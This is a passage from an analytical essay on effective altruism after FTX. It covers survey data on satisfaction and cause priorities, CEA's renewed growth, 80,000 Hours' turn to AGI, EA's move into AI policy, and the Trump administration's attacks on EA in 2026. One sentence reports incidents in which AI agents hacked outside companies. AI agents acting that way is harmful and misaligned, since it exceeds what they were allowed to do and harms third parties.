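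Respondents, however, recalled being even less satisfied on average just after FTX than they were when surveyed. But when Rethink Priorities matched people with their earlier answers, their average rating in late 2022 had been 7.4, which they later remembered as 6.9. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more details had come out. The December 2022 survey had also asked people to recall how they felt before the crisis, so the exact size of the first fall is uncertain too.

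About three quarters of the respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 22% named the way EA chooses between causes as a very important reason, 20% leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals, including 13% who named FTX. Most of the complaints about causes, made by 16% of those who gave reasons, were that EA focused too much on AI, other existential risks or longtermism. By the end of 2023, more of these respondents complained about the movement's priorities than about FTX, although recent events were probably fresher in their minds.

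While 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, only 4% had stopped working on EA projects and 3% had stopped donating. The true numbers are presumably higher, because people who had left altogether were unlikely to answer.

### Growth returns in 2025

In *CEA is growing again*, a February 2026 post from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Angelina Li reported that the number of people using CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. CEA had aimed for growth of 7.5–10%.

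| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors reading three or more pages of EA's main website | 31,000 | 40,208 |
| Newsletter subscribers clicking at least one link | 12,354 | 14,535 |
| Forum users logging in | 11,318 | 11,419 |
| Attendees at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 |
| Attendees at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 |
| Attendees at EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 |

The newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers by early 2026, more than in 2023. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that giving pledges at its conferences had risen by 76%, counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. Like-for-like spending had barely changed. CEA aimed for more modest growth of 10–15% in 2026 because it wanted to spend the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

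Some of the growth came from additional events, as CEA held nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three in 2024. One commenter also wanted figures for earlier years, because it is hard to tell without them whether 25% is unusual. The forum hardly grew. Its former lead wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that her team had prevented a further decline while CEA cut the site's resources.

CEA described its 2025 strategy as the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX. If nobody was trying hard to grow EA in 2023 and 2024, the decline in those years is weaker evidence that people were rejecting it. The recovery shows that FTX did not permanently stop EA from attracting people. It doesn't show which causes they came for, and in 2024 CEA had recommitted to promoting EA's principles rather than a particular cause.

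### AI becomes a top priority

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 members rated how much of EA's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". AI risk was the top priority for 35% and global health and poverty for 30%, but their average ratings were about equal. Animal welfare was the top priority for 21% and joined the highest-rated causes for the first time. Only AI risk and animal welfare were rated higher than in 2022.

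Asked to divide EA's resources between broad areas, members gave about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist work and 24% to near-term work for animals, so this was not a mass conversion to AI. The most engaged members gave 39% to longtermist work, compared with 30% among the rest. However, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers a separate survey, argues that its respondents were almost all highly engaged yet did not clearly favour longtermist causes.

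Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and agreement that EAs should defer to mainstream experts on most topics fell by about the same amount. One commenter questioned whether AI risk still belonged with longtermism, since many EAs expect serious danger within ten years and can worry about it without caring about distant generations. A member of the survey team replied that people who rated AI highly still gave almost twice as much to longtermist work as others did. Concern about AI may be starting to separate from longtermism, but the two were still correlated in 2024.

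### Was it FTX or AI?

AI's rating in the EA Survey has risen since it was first included, in a series that began in 2015, so FTX's collapse cannot have started the trend, though it could have sped it up. The survey's recent rounds were in 2020, 2022 and 2024. FTX's fallout, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came during the 2022 round or between it and the 2024 one, so the results cannot be used to separate members who changed their minds because of FTX from those who did so because of ChatGPT.

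FTX's collapse could also have raised AI's average rating by changing who stayed in EA, even if nobody changed their mind. In December 2022, the EAs who most favoured work on poverty and mental health were more troubled by the crisis and more likely to say they would distance themselves from EA. If they then left, the remaining members would care more about AI on average. One reader of that survey predicted a smaller and more longtermist movement. But such departures should also have raised the ratings of other longtermist causes, and the ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security fell. Something specific to AI must also have contributed, and the obvious candidate is progress in AI.

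The loss of FTX's money is also an unlikely reason for members to rate AI more highly, because the end of the Future Fund removed funding from AI safety. FTX's collapse more plausibly contributed by making "EA" awkward to mention, since people who wanted to continue the same work could call it "AI safety" instead. The 31% who dropped the name but continued their projects fit this explanation, although Rethink Priorities did not ask what they called themselves instead.

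The activity figures have a different problem, which is that FTX and AI probably pushed them in opposite directions. A commenter on the October 2023 compilation compared EA to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by 35%. Anyone told in September 2022 that public interest in AI risk was about to surge would have predicted faster growth for EA, so flat figures in 2023 could reflect a large loss from FTX offset by a large gain from AI. Estimating either effect would require guessing how EA would have grown without either.

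### What EA's leaders wanted

The EA Survey treats AI risk as one cause and does not distinguish laboratory research from work on laws. The best evidence on demand for policy work comes from the people who run EA's organisations. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for decision-makers in EA community-building. They rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills across EA over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, at 6.8, and government and policy expertise, management and media skills were also near the top. Respondents agreed more about policy expertise than about most other skills. They rated a wide variety of technical skills lower, and philosophical training, which had been prominent in EA's early years, scored 3.0.

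The leaders' median answer also valued good outreach to current policymakers at five times as much as outreach to students at the top 20 universities. Students were the second wave's audience in West's table. The leaders valued outreach to wealthy individuals even more, at 7.5 times, so money still mattered to them.

Their answers about what was scarce do not fit any single column of the table. The organisations at the meeting could have used another $86 million well over the next year. Yet the average respondent would have wanted the movement to receive about $2 million to make up for losing one potential recruit as promising as a typical junior hire, and over $7 million for a senior one. Several people found the survey difficult, and one was especially wary of these valuations, which respondents had to produce within minutes.

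The leaders did not want EA to become an AI movement either. They would have given AI 26.8% of EA's resources, about the same share as in a similar survey in 2019, while the shares for global health and farm animals had grown by about half. They agreed much less than leaders surveyed in 2023 that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas, though the guest lists differed. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people from outside EA, and most wanted separate student groups for EA and AI safety. This is close to the "spinning out" in two of West's three scenarios.

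Twenty-five people is a very small sample, and the organisers chose guests with EA's brand and funding in mind, which may have raised the ratings for media skills and wealthy donors. The skills question covered all of EA, so a respondent who wanted more policy experts could have been thinking of farm-animal laws or aid budgets as well as AI.

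## Career advice, policy jobs and the political reaction

The leaders surveyed in 2024 wanted more policy experts, but EA money was going into politics well before FTX failed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to found CSET, a Washington think tank. By September 2020 Open Philanthropy was also paying people to study for careers in AI policy or try them out, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*.

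Carrick Flynn made a much more public attempt in 2022, when he ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Despite his background in AI governance, he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried financed, spent more than $10 million supporting him. In May, six months before FTX collapsed, Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the winner's share.

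When FTX collapsed, EA lost Bankman-Fried, who had paid for its most expensive election campaign, though Flynn's defeat in that race might have put EAs off elections anyway. Training people for policy jobs is slower and cheaper than campaigning, and Open Philanthropy was already funding it before Bankman-Fried became a major donor.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

The clearest change in career advice came more than two years after FTX failed. 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025, in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff would now do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields, and less to build up the EA community.

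Staff at 80,000 Hours thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years earlier. They saw a chance to influence it "before laws and norms are set in place", and they had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. They did not give FTX as a reason. Its collapse had affected the organisation in other ways, and 80,000 Hours wrote in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that a long period of interim leadership followed, until Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024. That may have delayed a change of strategy, but it doesn't explain why the new strategy focused on AI.

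Some of 80,000 Hours' programmes changed much more than others. The job board kept listing non-AI jobs, with a higher bar, because adding them takes little time away from finding AI jobs. An article about another cause takes the place of one about AI, and 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Its career advisers already prioritised people interested in AI risk, but the podcast had covered all sorts of subjects and had more to change. 80,000 Hours also planned more headhunting, in which staff approach promising people about particular jobs.

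80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, though less prominently. Work on other risks could still qualify, because the staff planned to judge work by how much it would help AI go well, not by how closely it was related to AI. Pandemic prevention qualifies where AI makes biological weapons easier to build. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a commercially published edition of its general career guide, and still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

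The point about laws and norms is a reason to get involved in politics soon, but 80,000 Hours did not advise readers to choose government jobs over technical research. Its shift is good evidence that EA's main source of career advice turned towards AI, but weak evidence that it turned towards AI policy. 80,000 Hours still asked people to change careers, which is the request West's table lists for the second wave, but it recommended fewer causes.

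### Objections to the shift

A commenter called Rocky thought the new work was valuable but wanted it to have a new name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years becoming a place where newcomers could compare causes, and Rocky doubted that smaller projects could replace it quickly. Rocky also argued that short timelines make specialists in other causes more important, because if AGI is five years away, people who work on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

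An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that a separate AI website was still possible, but the harder question was what to do with the existing site and staff. The site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. The staff member conceded that the narrower focus might lose some of the usual audience, which could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI.

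Another forum member complained that 80,000 Hours had neither warned nor consulted the community. The member had moved from medicine to biosecurity after browsing the site's list of problems, and worried that students would now feel pushed into AI before they were ready to question it. Advance notice would have let organisations such as Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, prepare to fill the gap. One commenter replied that 80,000 Hours is independent and that notice would have softened the shock but changed little else. Another, who said that EA's most influential people had long focused on AI, preferred an organisation that was open about it.

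80,000 Hours called the strategy its default, with a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. It did not say what would make it reverse course, but planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was going wrong. One of the strategy's premises has since weakened. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the announcement's reference to AGI by 2030 to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%. The later forecast has not changed the strategy, which is consistent because someone starting work today will still be working in 2035.

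The organisation grew throughout. Between 2022 and 2024 its headcount rose by 53% and the time people spent on its content by 30%, 80,000 Hours reported. By the middle of 2025 that year's total was already more than double that of 2024, mostly because of a new video programme. A reader worked out that each hour of attention had become more expensive before the videos arrived:

- 2022: $6.66 million ÷ 446,000 hours = $14.90 per hour
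- 2024: $10.4 million ÷ 579,000 hours = $18.00 per hour

These figures measure attention. They don't show how many people changed jobs, or how many went into policy.

### Policy jobs in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, does count people who took policy jobs. It trains experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and places them for up to two years in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In a job advertisement in early 2026, the institute wrote that it had placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest group yet. In another advertisement it gave the total as over 100, perhaps because staff wrote that one later or counted differently.

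Some of these fellows work on biotechnology, and fellows do not have to be EAs, so we cannot infer from either number how many EAs moved into AI policy. The dates are more useful, because a programme already under way in 2022 is unlikely to have been a response to ChatGPT or FTX's bankruptcy, which both came in November of that year. Either event could still have helped it grow.

Horizon's funding shows a closer link to EA. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The next two funders on the list, which together gave $14 million, mainly pass on money for other donors, so the original donors are unclear.

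Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds AI governance directly, but its call for proposals excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". A project on biased hiring software, for example, would probably not qualify. Applicants may disagree with the funder's staff, who also disagree with one another.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis put Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 at roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly to AI safety, while about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. AI was the funder's largest commitment by then, but the $490 million includes technical research as well as policy, so it doesn't show whether money moved from one to the other.

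### Dropping the EA label

The best description of EAs moving into policy comes from the forum thread *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed*, in which Young (2024) asked how the movement had changed its mind. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities who had moved into AI policy, answered that many EAs had deleted "effective altruism" from their LinkedIn profiles and would only grudgingly admit to being "EA-adjacent". They were taking meetings in Washington, although EAs had once avoided politics because they thought it stopped people thinking clearly. The city had become a much bigger centre for EA, though the people working there wouldn't call it one. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical research group that had more or less declared defeat in 2022, had turned to policy.

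Wildeford named FTX's collapse and the 2023 pause letter as the two key events. Another commenter in Young's thread listed a move from technical AI safety research to governance and policy among the main changes. Sarah Levin objected that Wildeford had described changes in funding, public debate and tactics, not new ideas, and that an EA in 2014 would have recognised almost everything in the pause letter. Wildeford replied that in 2022 the usual answer to how to reduce AI risk had been roughly "I don't know", and that people had since produced many policy proposals. If he is right, those proposals are part of the reason EAs went to Washington.

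This is one person's account, and his job brought him into contact with the EAs most likely to have made the move. Nobody in the thread counted profiles or meetings. His account does fit the Rethink Priorities survey in which 31% of respondents had stopped using the name.

Embarrassment about FTX is only one possible motive for the profile edits. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum post critical of the trend, attributes the trend to a belief that EA has done its job by pointing people to AI. Those who hold this belief want to build organisations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology, and would have that motive even if FTX had never existed.

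### The attacks of September 2026

Politicians noticed EA anyway. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned in public over the dangers of AI. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development that month, after incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. President Trump's administration opposed a slowdown, and several of its members blamed EA. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, collected their statements:

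- Trump said on 14 September that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He was attacking fears about AI, and did not mention EA in the remarks Scribner quoted.
- The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.
- Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian".
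- Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.
- David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, put organisations with links to EA in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy". A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported on a memo circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there had written it, though the news agency AFP later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and cared more about foreigners, shrimp and possible machine minds than about American families.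 He or she also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of EA's network.

EA's opponents drew more on its odder beliefs than on FTX. One of West's readers had predicted in 2023 that opponents would bring up Bankman-Fried, and the adviser did. But Curi and Caputo found that the memo did not connect him to its main complaints, which were about veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds".

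Forlini explained the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they led to laws. The administration feared losing ground to China, and a slowdown could have hurt a stock market that depended on AI companies. EA was a convenient target because about 70% of its members are left-leaning and most are highly educated. The campaign did not obviously work. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cited, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and concern seemed to have grown since the attacks began, though the AI incidents and the companies' own warnings could easily explain that growth.

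### Documented ties and alleged coordination

Some links between EA and AI companies are on record. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and *Time* found close ties to EA among Anthropic's early staff and funders, according to Scribner. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, told *Wired* that EA is "not a theme of the organization", but the memo still targeted them.

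There is much less evidence for claims that EAs planned Coxon's resignation. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to a network of EAs and AI "doomers" before joining any AI company, and that the network helped to publicise his exit. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. Coxon wrote that the resignation was not a marketing stunt. Even if he knew many EAs and they shared his post, friends with the same worries would do that without a plan. Evidence of a plan would have to show who arranged what before he resigned.

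EA's opponents face similar allegations. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) identified more than 80 influencers who had "likely" taken money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of them attacking "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic mostly inferred the other payments, and attacks on doomers are not always aimed at EA.

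### EA's replies and its critics on the left

EA's organisations responded by trying to explain themselves. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, Zachary Robinson of CEA said that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because it had made people curious about EA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if that sometimes left its story untold.

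Robinson also rejected the idea that EA is the same as AI safety. He told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years received "much more money". Jacobin's figures show that this was wrong for EA's largest funder in its most recent full year. Coefficient Giving spent about three times as much on long-term risks as on global health in 2025. Robinson may have been including other donors, such as the many who give through GiveWell, or adding up earlier years.

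While Trump's officials accused EA of holding AI companies back, other critics thought it was too close to them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wanted "humanists" to lead the opposition to AI companies instead. This criticism increased around 19 November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected that the sale had made employees who were EAs or sympathetic to EA into multimillionaires, and some into billionaires. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had warned in September that billions of dollars would flow from Anthropic to EA. MacAskill had looked forward to such donations, but they would make EA groups that campaign for strict regulation dependent on people whose wealth could fall if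 those campaigns succeeded.

Davis argued in Jacobin that AI safety fails EA's own tests for choosing a cause. He thought it was no longer neglected, since investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, and not tractable, since nobody had a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. Anthropic's valuation doesn't show that safety is well funded, because it reflects the profits investors expect, not what anyone spends on safety. The second objection is stronger, especially as Davis added that much safety research has also made AI more capable, but it applies to technical research rather than policy. If nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, the case for laws that slow its development gets stronger, and EA money would do more good in policy than in technical research.
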